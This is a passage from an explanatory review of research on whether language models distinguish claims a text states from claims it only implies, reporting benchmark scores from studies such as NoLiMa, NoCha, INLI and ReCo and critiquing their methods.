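In *Inferential Question Answering*, Mozafari, Zamani and colleagues (2026) built 2.4 million passages out of hints that describe an answer without naming it. One question asks which Spanish-speaking footballer holds the most titles. Its passage describes a player from Argentina who played for Barcelona and won the World Cup and several Ballon d'Or awards, but never names Lionel Messi. For the test set, the researchers kept only questions that six small models had all failed to answer without a passage.

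They first tested search systems, which pick out passages for a model to read. A passage counted as useful if at least one of three small models could answer correctly from it. One system, BGE, found a useful passage among its top 100 results for 94.3 per cent of the questions when it searched Wikipedia, and for 71.9 per cent when it searched MS MARCO, another widely used collection. It did so for only 30.2 per cent when it searched the hint passages.

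In the next test, which was of reading, Google's Gemma 3 4B correctly answered up to 90.2 per cent of the questions when the researchers supplied the hints directly, but no more than 15.3 per cent when it depended on a search system. Most of the loss in accuracy therefore came from the search. The 90.2 per cent figure is generous because it counts a question as answered if any of up to 325 selections and orderings of the hints led to the right answer. Under the same rule, Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B scored 62.5 per cent and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B scored 40.7 per cent.

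Some of that variation probably reflects what the models know, because a model that has never learned who Messi is can't name him, however well it reads the passage. Mozafari and colleagues also don't give reading scores for passages that state the answer, so their study shows a gap in searching but doesn't measure whether there is one in reading.

*NoLiMa* (2025), the long-text benchmark whose questions avoid the wording of the evidence, shows a similar pattern within a single document. Adobe Research's *NoLiMa* (2025), the project's results page, gives scores by length in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model processes:

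| Model | Up to 1,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.0% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3% | 42.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.6% | 29.8% |
| OpenAI o3, ten hardest items | 100.0% | 58.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten hardest items | 99.1% | 58.6% |

Most of these models answer almost perfectly when the text is short, so their errors in long texts are mainly failures to find the key sentence. The o3 scores were added to the page in July 2025. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the size of these drops is out of date.

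Longer texts also make stated answers harder to find, but the effect can be much smaller. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on NoLiMa and on a more ordinary question-answering task. As the text grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model's score fell from 36.7 to 17.2 per cent on NoLiMa and from 86.4 to 77.0 per cent on the other task. Changing how the model handles word positions raised its NoLiMa score at 4,000 tokens to 56.5 per cent, which suggests that it could answer some of the questions it had missed once it could locate the evidence.

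### True and false claims about novels

*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) tested models on whole books. Its benchmark, NoCha, has 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 novels, most of them published in 2023 or 2024. For each pair, someone who had read the book wrote one true claim and one false claim about the same event or character. A model sees one claim at a time with the full text, and gets credit for a pair only if it judges both claims correctly.

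GPT-4o did best, with 55.8 per cent of pairs correct. On single claims it scored 76.7 per cent, about 21 points below the 97.4 per cent that Karpinska and colleagues report for human readers. The human figure is also for single claims, so comparing it with the model's score on pairs would double the gap to 42 points.

For 121 pairs, the researchers also recorded how much of the book a reader must read to check the claims. The commercial models averaged 59.8 per cent on pairs that needed only a sentence or two, 47.6 per cent on those that needed a longer passage, and 41.6 per cent on those that needed the whole book. This drop doesn't measure the difference between stated and implied claims, because a single sentence can imply something and a reader may need many chapters to check a fact that the book states in pieces. The 59.8 per cent figure also comes from only about 15 pairs.

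The length of the text was enough to cause some of the errors. On collections of short stories, Claude 3 Opus scored up to 44.5 points lower when it received the whole collection instead of only the relevant story.

Some errors resemble GPT-4's "not specified" answers. In one novel, the ghost of the heroine's grandmother cheers her up with music and tries to protect her from an evil spirit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected a true claim that the ghost was benevolent, saying the text didn't "explicitly state" that she was entirely benevolent. The model correctly judged 83.5 per cent of false claims but only 55.3 per cent of true ones, and a tendency to demand explicit statements may explain part of that difference. Shultz and colleagues would have given such caution half a point, but NoCha gives it none because it permits only true or false as answers.

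The NoCha team added 164 pairs from 13 more books in November 2024, according to the project's website, *A Novel Challenge for long-context language models*. The team keeps most of the data private so that developers can't train on it, which makes the benchmark a good candidate for testing newer models.

### Gaps that come from the questions

Stated questions also vary in difficulty. *A linguistically-motivated evaluation methodology for unraveling model's abilities in reading comprehension tasks* (Antoine, Bechet and colleagues, 2024) measured this with 1,785 questions about French texts, whose answers appear in the passages. Annotators had marked the type of situation each question concerned (such as an attack), the word that signals it, and its details (such as who attacked). Antoine and colleagues compared human-graded scores on questions with and without each of seven features.

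The six models scored about the same when the question used a different signal word from the passage, with changes ranging from 3 points lower to 1 point higher. Some models lost more when they had to trace a pronoun or description back to a name. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral lost 2 points, while mT5, an older Google model, lost 15.

Antoine and colleagues found that two other features predicted lower scores most reliably. Scores were 1 to 4 points lower when the passage gave no more than two details of the situation, and 1 to 5 points lower when many different words could signal that type of situation. On an English dataset, 48 models scored an average of 3.8 and 3.2 F1 points lower, respectively, when these features were present. The English results are less certain because GPT-3.5 identified the situations, and human checkers found about a quarter of a sample of 50 wrong.

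A gap of three or four points between stated and implied questions could therefore come from features like these. Comparing questions about the same passages, with a similar mix of main ideas and details, reduces the problem. Grading can also create a gap. It probably did for FairytaleQA, where human answers to implicit questions had few words in common with one another.

*MixRea* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 2,246 multiple-choice questions about short stories. It uses "explicit" for a condition given in the question and "implicit" for a clue that GPT-4o wrote into the story. It reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro handled explicit information correctly 91.4 per cent of the time and implicit information 76.5 per cent. For GPT-4o, the figures were 91.5 and 66.6 per cent.

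Each option combines two events, one for the explicit condition and one for the implicit clue. Three of the four options have the right event for the condition, but only two have the right event for the clue. The published scores appear to count how often a model chose an option with the right event for each. If so, a model choosing at random would score 75 per cent on explicit information and 50 per cent on implicit information, a gap of 25 points.

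The correction used earlier for closed-book accuracy also works with chance as the baseline:

| Model | Explicit | Implicit | Gap before correction | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66% | 53% | 15 points | 13 points |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 33% | 25 points | 33 points |

The gap survives for both models, but the corrected scores put GPT-4o much further behind Gemini than the original ones do.

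Even the corrected gap only partly reflects a failure to infer. When Cai and colleagues tested the explicit and implicit parts separately, the models did fairly well on both. Accuracy dropped when the models had to combine the two, even in a version that stated the hidden clue outright, and it dropped further when the clue stayed implicit. MixRea therefore mostly measures whether a model uses all the relevant information at once, which is part of reading but a different ability from drawing a single inference.

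### Why a zero gap is not enough

A small test can miss a real gap. Even a perfect score on 44 questions is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 7 per cent. A researcher needs about 430 independent questions of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop from 95 to 90 per cent accuracy. Very easy questions can also hide a gap, because a model may answer all of them correctly, whether stated or implied.

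Suppose, though, that a large and well-matched test finds no gap. The model can then answer implied questions as reliably as stated ones, but it may have no idea which are which. Three invented models show how the gap and the ability to label can come apart:

| Invented model | Stated questions correct | Implied questions correct | Gap | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything, guesses the labels | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 50% |
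| Answers everything, knows the labels | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 100% |
| Answers only what the passage states, knows the labels | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 100% |

The first two models have identical accuracy, so their scores cannot distinguish them. The third has the largest possible gap between accuracy on stated and implied questions because it detects every implied answer and withholds it.

After training on both explicit and implicit biographies, Llama 3.2 did slightly better on the implicit ones. But it could only output one of five occupations, so it had no way to indicate whether a biography stated the occupation or implied it.

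A positive gap is just as ambiguous. GPT-4's gap on the Discourse Comprehension Test comes entirely from the six replies in which it declined to answer. If Shultz and colleagues had managed to get a yes or no each time, and GPT-4 had guessed correctly, there would have been no gap, and its scores would have contained no evidence that it might have been treating implied answers differently from stated ones.

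## Asking the model which answers are stated and which are inferred

A more direct test is to give a model a passage and a claim and ask whether the passage states the claim or only implies it. The INLI dataset suits this test because Havaldar and colleagues gave every passage one claim for each of their four labels.

### How Gemini-Pro wrote the claims

The passages started as entries in four older datasets. Two hold indirect answers to yes/no questions, each labelled with the answer the speaker meant. The other two hold judgements about social behaviour, for example that a food fight in a restaurant is taboo. Google's Gemini-Pro expanded the social entries into short scenes, and a template turned the questions and answers into conversations between people with random names. Gemini-Pro then wrote a claim stating what each passage implied, and altered it to produce the other three claims.

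In one passage, Jeanette tries many times to settle a noise problem with her neighbour and then reluctantly complains to her homeowners' association. The explicit claim is that she filed a complaint about the neighbour's behaviour. The implied claim is that she thinks bad neighbours should be held accountable for their disruptive behaviour. For the neutral claim, Gemini-Pro changed the disruptive behaviour to parking violations.

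Havaldar and colleagues derived all four claims from the same sentence to make them look alike, after other methods had failed. When they requested each kind of claim with a separate prompt, many claims didn't fit their labels. Asking Gemini-Pro to justify each claim fixed that, but the neutral claims were much shorter and nearly all the contradictions contained a negation, so a model could have guessed those labels from the claim alone.

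### What models scored on INLI

Havaldar and colleagues first trained T5-XXL, a large version of Google's T5 model, on four older NLI datasets in turn. They then counted how many of INLI's explicit and implied claims each trained model accepted as entailed:

| Training dataset | Explicit claims accepted | Implied claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 94.3% | 50.0% |
| MNLI | 96.5% | 52.8% |
| WANLI | 90.5% | 52.5% |
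| ANLI | 98.3% | 71.4% |

The paper likens the scores near 50 per cent to random guessing, but the high scores on explicit claims show that these models weren't guessing. A model that picked at random from the three usual NLI labels would also accept only a third of the claims. The models may have learned a stricter rule, that entailment requires certainty. The passages only suggest many of INLI's implied claims, such as the one about the shocked diners, so "neutral" is a reasonable label for them under that rule.

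In August 2024, the team gave six general-purpose models eight worked examples and asked them to choose one of INLI's four labels for each claim. The table compares them with T5 models trained on INLI, including one that never saw the passages:

| Model | Accuracy on all claims | Accuracy on implied claims |
|---|---|---|
| T5-XXL, trained on INLI | 92.4% | 88.5% |
| T5-Small, trained on INLI | 81.3% | 73.1% |
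| Gemini-Pro | 77.0% | 62.8% |
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | 64.5% |
| GPT-4o | 74.9% | 60.8% |
| Mistral Large | 74.4% | 73.5% |
| Gemini Flash | 73.7% | 63.9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.6% | 73.8% |
| T5-XXL, trained on the claims without the passages | 59.5% | 68.4% |

Havaldar and colleagues write that every model did worse on implied claims than on the full dataset, but Claude 3 Sonnet did better on them.

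These scores don't show which wrong labels the models chose. If GPT-4o labelled an implied claim "explicit", it failed to distinguish implied claims from stated ones, whereas a "neutral" label may mean that it correctly treated the claim as unstated but rated the inference as too weak.

The models also had less guidance than the human annotators. Their prompt described an explicit claim as a valid inference that is "explicitly stated in the passage", without explaining that synonyms, paraphrases and pronouns count as explicit. The annotators had the full definition and a practice round. A model that took the prompt literally would label some paraphrases as implied, which would count as an error on INLI.

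### Whether generated claims make the labels too easy

A T5-XXL model trained only to separate INLI's explicit claims from its implied ones reached 97.3 per cent accuracy. This doesn't establish that a model can learn the distinction, because the model could have learned how Gemini-Pro words each kind of claim without learning to compare a claim with its passage.

The T5-XXL model that never saw the passages could often label claims correctly from their wording alone. It was right on 68.4 per cent of implied claims and 72.7 per cent of explicit ones, while random guessing among the four labels would get 25 per cent. On implied claims it beat four of the six prompted models, which did have the passages. The comparison favours T5-XXL, which had trained on thousands of INLI claims, while the prompted models had seen eight. Still, if it had only needed to choose between "explicit" and "implied",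 it would have been right at least 70 per cent of the time without the passages.

Havaldar and colleagues consider the overall figure of 59.5 per cent similar to those for older datasets, which range from 51.6 to 70.9 per cent. The older datasets have three labels, so guessing scores higher on them. After correcting for chance, INLI's claims reveal about as much about the correct label as MNLI's, less than SNLI's, and considerably more than those of ANLI and WANLI.

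Some clues are easy to spot. Implied claims based on social norms are usually about norms, while explicit claims aren't. In an earlier version of the dataset, the team noticed that implied claims tended to contain words such as "inappropriate" and "disrespectful". The published claim about the shocked diners still describes the food fight as "inappropriate".

Copied words are another clue that a claim is explicit. Gemini-Pro paraphrased most of the claims as a last step, but the team exempted explicit claims about conversations because rewording them might have changed their labels. These make up half of all the explicit claims. For example, Alicia answers an invitation with "I could do with a stiff drink", and the explicit claim is that Alicia could do with a stiff drink, so a program that counted shared words would label it correctly.

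The trained model did learn something that carries over to other text. Havaldar and colleagues used it to label claims from the four older datasets. Two of the researchers checked 80 of its labels by hand and agreed with 92 per cent. Their kappa corresponds to agreeing with each other on about 88 per cent, which is about as often as they agreed with the model.

Models scored lower on the kind of text they had not been trained on. A model trained to use all four labels on the conversations scored 96.5 per cent on further conversations but 69.5 per cent on the social scenes. A model trained on the social scenes scored 91.3 per cent on further scenes and 79.6 per cent on conversations. These scores are all far above chance, but a model that had learned the general distinction should show a smaller drop when the topic changes. The 97.3 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of how well a model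 would label claims about an ordinary contract or news report.

### ReCo and the claim about self-awareness

ReCo avoids the problem of generated claims because its statements come from real English exams. Hwang and colleagues tested whether eight models, mostly from 2024, could answer the exam items and whether they could describe what answering each item required.

They reported macro F1, which calculates an F1 score for each label and averages the results, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. They also gave micro F1, which counts every item equally and is close to plain accuracy here. GPT-4o's scores show why the choice matters:

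| Task | Macro F1 | Micro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a statement is true | 84.4 | 89.4 |
| Tell a contradicted statement from one that is not given | 85.5 | 87.8 |
| Tell an inference from a rewording or reordering | 79.8 | 80.0 |
| Tell a paraphrase from a verbatim restatement | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| Detect a change in the order of phrases | 63.3 | 65.4 |
| Count the sentences needed as evidence | 44.6 | 71.9 |

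Detecting inferences is the task closest to separating implied answers from stated ones. GPT-4o was right about four times in five, and the best model, the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small, reached a macro F1 of 82.4. GPT-4o scored 8 points lower at counting evidence sentences than at detecting inferences by micro F1. By macro F1 the gap is 35 points, with a score of 44.6 on counting, because macro F1 gives rare counts, such as five or six sentences, the same weight as common ones.

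GPT-4o miscounted mostly because it listed too few sentences. On average, the experts had also picked 89 per cent of the sentences it listed, but it found only 79 per cent of the sentences they picked. An incomplete list is a shortcoming when a model is meant to show the basis of an inference, because the missing sentence may be the one that a reader would dispute.

When the models had to choose among all five of ReCo's transformation levels, GPT-4o labelled 89 per cent of the inferences correctly. But it also mislabelled 39 per cent of the plain paraphrases as inferences, compared with 37 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B and 24 per cent for Mistral Small. There were only a few dozen paraphrases, but all three models erred in this direction. They seem to have applied a narrower definition of paraphrase than the annotators did.

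Hwang and colleagues conclude that models are better at reasoning than at recognising their own reasoning, an ability psychologists call metacognitive awareness. Their best example is the story in which Sadness says that she needs to be by herself. GPT-4o had to decide how much evidence supports the statement that Sadness wanted to stay alone. Its explanation used two sentences from the story, one to establish who was speaking and the next for what she said, but it answered that a single sentence was enough.

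That explanation is inconsistent, but the scores as a whole don't measure self-awareness. ReCo's labels record what people needed to solve an item. GPT-4o may have solved it differently, so a label that disagreed with the experts could still correctly describe how GPT-4o did it. In the task about the amount of evidence, the prompt specified whether each statement was true, so the models had no answer of their own to explain.

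To test self-awareness, a researcher would have to establish what the model relied on. The researcher could delete each sentence in turn, record which deletions changed the model's answer, and compare those sentences with the ones the model listed as evidence. If GPT-4o still gave the right answer about Sadness without the sentence that identifies the speaker, "single sentence" would fairly describe what it had used.

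The objection doesn't affect ReCo's value as a test of labelling, because whether a passage states a claim depends on the passage and the claim, not on how anyone worked out the answer. On the simplified scale of word matching, paraphrase and inference, Mistral Small's best macro F1 was 82.0, close to the 84.9 that Hwang and colleagues report for people. The human score is also inflated, because the answer key is based on the annotators' own votes.

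Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model from Alibaba, did worse on the three-level scale when it reasoned at length before answering. It scored 69.4 with this thinking mode on and 78.2 with it off. Hwang and colleagues suggest that choosing these labels depends more on quickly recognizing patterns than on extended reasoning. Longer reasoning might also lead a model to find a small inferential step in every paraphrase, though nobody has tested that explanation on ReCo.

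The drop of nearly nine points is weak evidence for either idea. The older Qwen2.5-32B scored from 46.6 to 74.0 on the same task, depending on the prompt and how the team sampled its answers. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its score from 62.3 to 73.9. Reasoning before labelling can evidently help or hurt, so a fair test should include runs with and without it.

### Where readers and models draw the line

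INLI and ReCo compare models with specialists. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues, 2026) compares Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4o mini with several hundred non-specialist readers. It uses 15 short texts from SocialIQA, which describes social situations, and 15 from COPA, which contains brief statements of events.

De Santis and colleagues first had each model extract the facts that a text expresses directly. In separate prompts, they asked it to list everything a reader could infer and then to judge whether each inference was reasonable. They counted the extracted facts as "factual", the accepted inferences as "deducible" and the rejected ones as "wrong". People then sorted the same claims under those three headings, with 205 students working on SocialIQA and 75 paid online workers on COPA. The majority vote decided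 each claim's human label.

The published percentages for Mistral on SocialIQA correspond to 71 claims:

| | People: factual | People: deducible | People: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral: factual | 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Mistral: deducible | 7 | 20 | 2 |
| Mistral: wrong | 0 | 13 | 3 |

Of the 31 claims that people called factual, Mistral had treated 7 (23 per cent) as deducible. De Santis and colleagues attribute this to the models counting a claim as factual only when its wording nearly matched the text, whereas people also accepted paraphrases. GPT-4o and the other models that mistook ReCo's paraphrases for inferences made the same kind of error.

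Mistral was also stricter about inferences, rejecting 13 (37 per cent) of the 35 claims that people called deducible. A model this strict would often answer "not given" when most readers think the text implies an answer.

Both percentages are imprecise because there were so few claims. The true rates could plausibly be from 11 to 40 per cent for factual claims and from 23 to 54 per cent for deducible ones. Even those ranges are too narrow, because the claims came from only 15 texts, with several from each.

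Mistral's results differed on COPA, where it produced 203 claims. It treated 5 of 30 factual claims (17 per cent) as deducible and rejected only 24 of 151 deducible ones (16 per cent). It also kept 16 of the 22 claims that people called wrong, so it was no longer consistently the stricter judge. De Santis and colleagues suggest that COPA's short, factual texts give people less reason to accept an inference, but caution that the two datasets also had different groups of readers.

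People's standard depended on how the question was asked. On SocialIQA, they first judged 13 of the 16 claims that Mistral rejected to be deducible. But when a later part of the same form showed them a selection of rejected claims and asked whether they agreed with the rejection, they agreed on 75 per cent. On COPA, they first judged 24 of 30 rejected claims to be deducible, then agreed with every rejection they reviewed. The selections were small and may have differed from the claims in the table, but the contrast is large enough to cast doubt on whether Mistral was too strict and people were right.

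Mistral's strictness also depended on its instructions. The screening prompt told it not to be excessively strict, but one of the worked examples rejected the inference that two people who had been classmates for five years were friends. Different examples could have produced a different rejection rate. People also sorted a finished list of claims, but De Santis and colleagues never asked the model to do this. A claim counted as "deducible" because it first appeared when the model was listing inferences, which could happen simply because the model had missed it while listing facts.

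The opposite error, treating an unsupported claim as factual, was rarer but more serious. In one COPA text, a sales associate accuses a girl of stealing, and the model labeled the claim that the girl steals as factual. In a SocialIQA text, Robin knows that Kai wants her to like Kai's outfit, so she says that she loves it, and the model labeled the claim that she loves it as factual. People judged both claims wrong. The texts state only that the sales associate made an accusation and that Robin paid a compliment, so a user who trusted the label would mistake each remark for a fact.

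De Santis and colleagues tried an ordinary NLI model as an outside check. Of Mistral's claims about SocialIQA, it classified as entailed 85 per cent of those that people called factual and 17 per cent of those they called deducible. An NLI model could therefore be used to roughly label claims as stated or inferred, much as the T5 models trained on older datasets accepted explicit claims but not implied ones. But this NLI model also classified as entailed the claims that the girl stole and that Robin loved the outfit.

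### Separating wording from certainty

A model that gives an unexpected label may disagree about whether the passage words the claim or about how certain the inference is. Asking for a single label mixes these two judgements. A researcher can separate them with three yes/no questions:

1. Does the passage say this, in its own words or in a close paraphrase?
2. Could everything in the passage be true and this claim still be false?
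3. Would an ordinary reader of the passage think this claim very likely?

After contradicted claims are removed, the model's answers determine which of the four categories each remaining claim belongs to, as in the procedure for human labellers. If a model answers "yes" to both of the first two questions, its answers contradict each other, which would not show if the model gave only a single label.

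The claims should also be hard to label by counting shared words, as these four about the ferry passage are:

| Claim | Words shared with the passage | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| The final boat is scheduled for 9 p.m. | Few | Stated |
| Mara reached the quay after the last ferry was due to leave. | Nearly all | Entailed |
| Mara reached the quay too late for the last ferry. | Most | Suggested |
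| The travellers reached the inn on Friday. | All | Not given |

As with INLI, the test is worth running without the passages to see how well the model can label the claims from their wording alone. The results should show how often the model confused each pair of labels, as De Santis and colleagues' tables do, because an accuracy score treats mistaking a paraphrase for an inference the same as mistaking an accusation for a fact.

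All three studies asked about claims that somebody supplied or that the model produced as part of an exercise. Users are more likely to ask a model about an answer it has just given. A researcher could test whether this matters by having a model answer questions and label its own answers as stated or inferred, then asking it to label the same claims in new conversations. If the model called claims "stated" more often in the original conversations, its labels would be less reliable in the setting where users most need them.

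### Looking for the distinction inside the model

A model might encode whether a claim is stated or implied without being able to report it. Researchers look for this information in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each word at each layer.

One method is to change a model's hidden states and see whether its answer changes. Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023) did this with ALBERT, a Google language model from 2019, in *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*. They used 200 pairs of sentences such as "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful" and "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't available". The last word determines whether "he" is Paul or George, and a reader needs to know how phone calls work to see why. The model had to choose the right name for the pronoun.

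The researchers ran both sentences through the model and copied part of the hidden state from one run into the other. They measured how far this moved the model away from the right name:

effect = (odds of the right name before the swap) ÷ (odds of the right name after it)

An effect well above 1 means that the answer depended on information in the swapped part. In a comparison set, grammar determined the answer. After "They tried to call George but", the verb "weren't" agrees with "they" and "wasn't" agrees with "George", so the model needs no knowledge of phone calls.

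The model processed the two kinds of sentence through partly different routes. With the grammatical clue, information passed fairly directly from the verb to the pronoun. When the sentence required knowledge about phone calls, information from the last word spread first to other positions, such as the comma, then to the two names and finally to the pronoun. Swapping synonyms such as "available" and "accessible" had no significant effect, so the result wasn't due merely to changing a word.

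Yamakoshi and colleagues use the term "situation model" for the unstated picture of who is doing what, but they doubt that they have shown that ALBERT has one. It could be relying on associations between words, since "tasty" fits a pie better than a boat regardless of the rest of the sentence. A further check made this seem unlikely. ALBERT also chose correctly in both sentences for only 31.5 per cent of the pairs, compared with 94.1 per cent for people, and the main analysis covers only the pairs it got right. Finding separate routes also doesn't establish that the model keeps a record of which one it used.

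Another method is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a property from the model's hidden states. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) used probes to detect whether a user wanted an honest evaluation or just recognition. Some messages stated this, for example by asking to hear the flaws. In others, the model had to infer it from context. The probes scored 0.87 to 0.95 on inferred wishes across six models, while a classifier that used only the words in the message scored 0.65.

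A probe trained only on stated wishes also worked perfectly on hand-written messages that never stated one, such as a user's remark about being six months sober and wanting to tell someone. The models apparently represent a wish in much the same way whether or not the user states it, which resembles Kintsch's proposal that readers store inferences and statements alike. This is useful for understanding people, but it doesn't help distinguish stated wishes from implied ones. The models might still record that difference elsewhere in their hidden states, because these probes tested only for what the user wanted.

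A model's hidden states can also contain information that doesn't appear in its answers. *Structured but Silent* (2026) compared probes with direct questions on a different task, classifying the capabilities that a user's query calls for. For 29.6 per cent of 920 queries, the probes predicted all three labels correctly from Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states while the model, when asked, got at least one wrong. The reverse happened for 3.6 per cent. Part of the probes' advantage may come from training, since they learned from labelled data and the model saw four examples. If the same gap exists for stated and implied claims, asking a model for labels will underestimate the information in its hidden states.

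Developers can also train a model to make this distinction. *One Sentence, Two Embeddings* (2025) uses INLI to give each sentence two numerical representations, one for its explicit meaning and one for its implicit meaning. This is not evidence that other models learn the distinction without such training, and the method depends on the same generated claims as the 97.3 per cent result.

The paired biographies that Stramiglio and colleagues created would be a better starting point for a probe, because each pair expresses the same fact once explicitly and once by implication. A researcher could train a probe to tell which version a model had read, then test it on new facts in biographies by other writers. The probe would need to beat a classifier that uses only the words. Even then, the model might not use the information the probe detects. *What do your logits know?* (2026) points out that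 a probe measures what is available in the hidden states, not what affects the output. To test whether the model uses the information, the researcher would have to swap the relevant part of the hidden state between the two versions, as Yamakoshi and colleagues did, and check whether the model's label changed from "stated" to "implied".

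## Finding answers that claim too much or too little

A model that labels claims correctly when asked may still state them too strongly or too weakly in an ordinary answer. Over-inference is reporting as fact what the passage only suggests or doesn't give, as when models gave the plausible wrong answers in SQuAD 2.0. Over-caution is answering "not given" when the passage implies the answer. GPT-4's "not specified" replies may be examples, and so may Mistral's rejections of inferences that most readers accepted. Both errors follow recognisable patterns, and researchers can test for each pattern with a few short passages.

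### Hopes, beliefs and allegations

A text can mention a claim without presenting it as true. If a speaker hopes that Crown Princess Mary of Denmark has had a baby boy, that doesn't establish that anyone has given birth, so a model would be wrong to answer "yes" when asked whether someone has. If the speaker is happy that she has had a boy, the answer is yes, because the speaker takes the birth for granted.

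Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, gave models pairs of texts and asked whether the second was true, false or neutral given the first. The table shows how often people and three of the models answered "true":

| First text | Right answer | People | GPT-4 (June 2023) | ChatGPT (March 2023) | LLaMA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | True | 100% | 100% | 53% | 31% |
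| "We are happy that...", "She realized that..." | True | 100% | 100% | 72% | 32% |
| "I hope...", "They believe..." | Neutral | 0% | 97% | 57% | 30% |
| Statement with "allegedly", "supposedly" or a similar word | Neutral | 0% | 61% | 80% | 90% |

GPT-4 treated hopes and beliefs almost exactly like established facts. It did better with some other inferences. For example, it accepted statements like "She planted pansies" 70 per cent of the time after a plain sentence about blue and purple pansies, but 44 per cent of the time when the sentence began with words such as "I think". LLaMA 2 answered "true" to about 30 per cent of the questions in each of the first three rows, so its lower error rate on hopes and beliefs doesn't mean it distinguished them from facts.

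The last row covers nine adverbs, including "probably" and "presumably". If a text says that people were probably living in a house, most readers will think they likely were. The test had no "likely" option, so a model had to overstate the claim or call it neutral. The missing option doesn't explain wrong answers about "I hope".

Presuppositions can also mislead a model. The sentence "The owner was aware that these persons were allegedly inhabiting the home" takes for granted that someone made an allegation, but not that the allegation was true. GPT-4's rate of wrong "true" answers rose from 61 to 70 per cent when sentences with "allegedly" and similar words were put after phrases such as "was aware that".

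Newer models that reason before answering seem to handle ordinary presuppositions better. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that turning on reasoning raised the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on presuppositions by 22 percentage points. They didn't test hopes or allegations, so it is unclear whether newer models make fewer errors on those.

### Hypothetical statements

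If a passage says only that the Zogloxians, an invented people, might have fought for women's rights, it doesn't establish what they fought for. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, used examples like this so that models couldn't answer from memory. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA 2 and Mixtral on 50 questions for each type of statement.

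All the models were nearly perfect when the passage stated the fact plainly, but their scores fell sharply when it used "might have" or a conditional. One passage says that the Zogloxians would have fought for women's rights if their society had been progressive. When asked what they fought for, ChatGPT answered "Women's rights". In about 95 per cent of its errors on qualified and negated statements, it answered as if the qualification weren't there.

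The models had to copy an answer from the passage or return "None", so they couldn't answer "possibly women's rights". A model that ignored "might have" would give the same answer as one that accounted for it and returned the best candidate. Answering "women's rights" is a clearer failure with the conditional, which suggests that the Zogloxians did *not* fight for women's rights.

Models did even worse when the hypothetical matched information they had learned in training. One passage says that if Ryan Reynolds had made different romantic choices, he would have been married to Scarlett Johansson in 2012. When asked whom he was married to that year, a model answered "Scarlett Johansson". Telling the models to use only the passage helped. For most of them, it helped further to ask whether the passage contained evidence for the answer, and to change the answer to "unanswerable" if the model's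 reply was no. Neither fix removed the problem. These models all date from 2023, so the errors may be much rarer now.

### Sequences read as causes

Readers often assume that an earlier event caused a later one. Suppose a passage reads, "The council closed the car park in May. In June the bakery shut." A model asked why the bakery shut might answer, "Because the council closed the car park," but the bakery may have shut for another reason, such as the baker retiring.

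Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*. Their dataset, ImplicatureX, includes 31 *Wall Street Journal* excerpts with unstated causal links. Each comes with a conclusion that readers tend to draw and a follow-up sentence that undermines it. One excerpt suggests that Fuji apples keep as long as Granny Smiths, and the follow-up casts doubt on the experiments.

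OpenAI's GPT-5.4 accepted 90 per cent of the conclusions, the same share as people did. After the follow-up, people became less confident in 90 per cent of them, but GPT-5.4 did so in only 65 per cent, or 87 per cent with reasoning switched on. Reasoning may help a model notice that later text has undermined a causal link, although the set is so small that each excerpt accounts for three percentage points. The study doesn't show how often models report a suggested cause as fact, because the models could answer only "true" or "false".

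### "Some" read as "not all" or as "all"

The ferry passage says "some of the other travellers" were in the café, which suggests but doesn't state that not all of them were. If asked whether they were all there, a model should answer "probably not". Answering "no" would treat the suggestion as fact, and answering "yes" would treat "some" as "all".

Kou and colleagues gave 47 models sentences such as "Some boys play" and asked whether they would conclude that the speaker believes not all boys play. They varied only how much each model reasoned before answering. With reasoning, Qwen3-32B drew the "not all" conclusion 51 percentage points less often. GPT-5 drew it 21 points less often at high reasoning effort than at minimal effort. Of the 40 models with downloadable weights, 30 became more literal about "some" or about "or", which usually suggests "not both". A few models became less literal,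 including DeepSeek V4-Pro, which drew the "not all" conclusion 9 points more often.

When Kou and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning after 128 tokens, the model drew the "not all" conclusion 37 points more often than with no reasoning. After 1,024 tokens, it did so 22 points less often. The model apparently reached the ordinary interpretation first and later switched to the literal one.

This pattern therefore persists, and reasoning often makes it worse. The literal reading is right if the user asks what must be true, but too cautious if the user asks what the speaker meant.

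A model that answers "not all" may not have used the passage. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B accepted every "not all" conclusion in their dataset even when the sentence containing "some" was missing. This test therefore also needs a closed-book baseline.

How the question is asked also matters. In *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Cho (2026) tested small Flan-T5 and Qwen2 models on 60 pairs of words, such as "good" and "excellent". Nearly all the models did much better when choosing between "The movie is not excellent" and "The movie is excellent" than when judging each sentence separately.

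### Cautious findings made general

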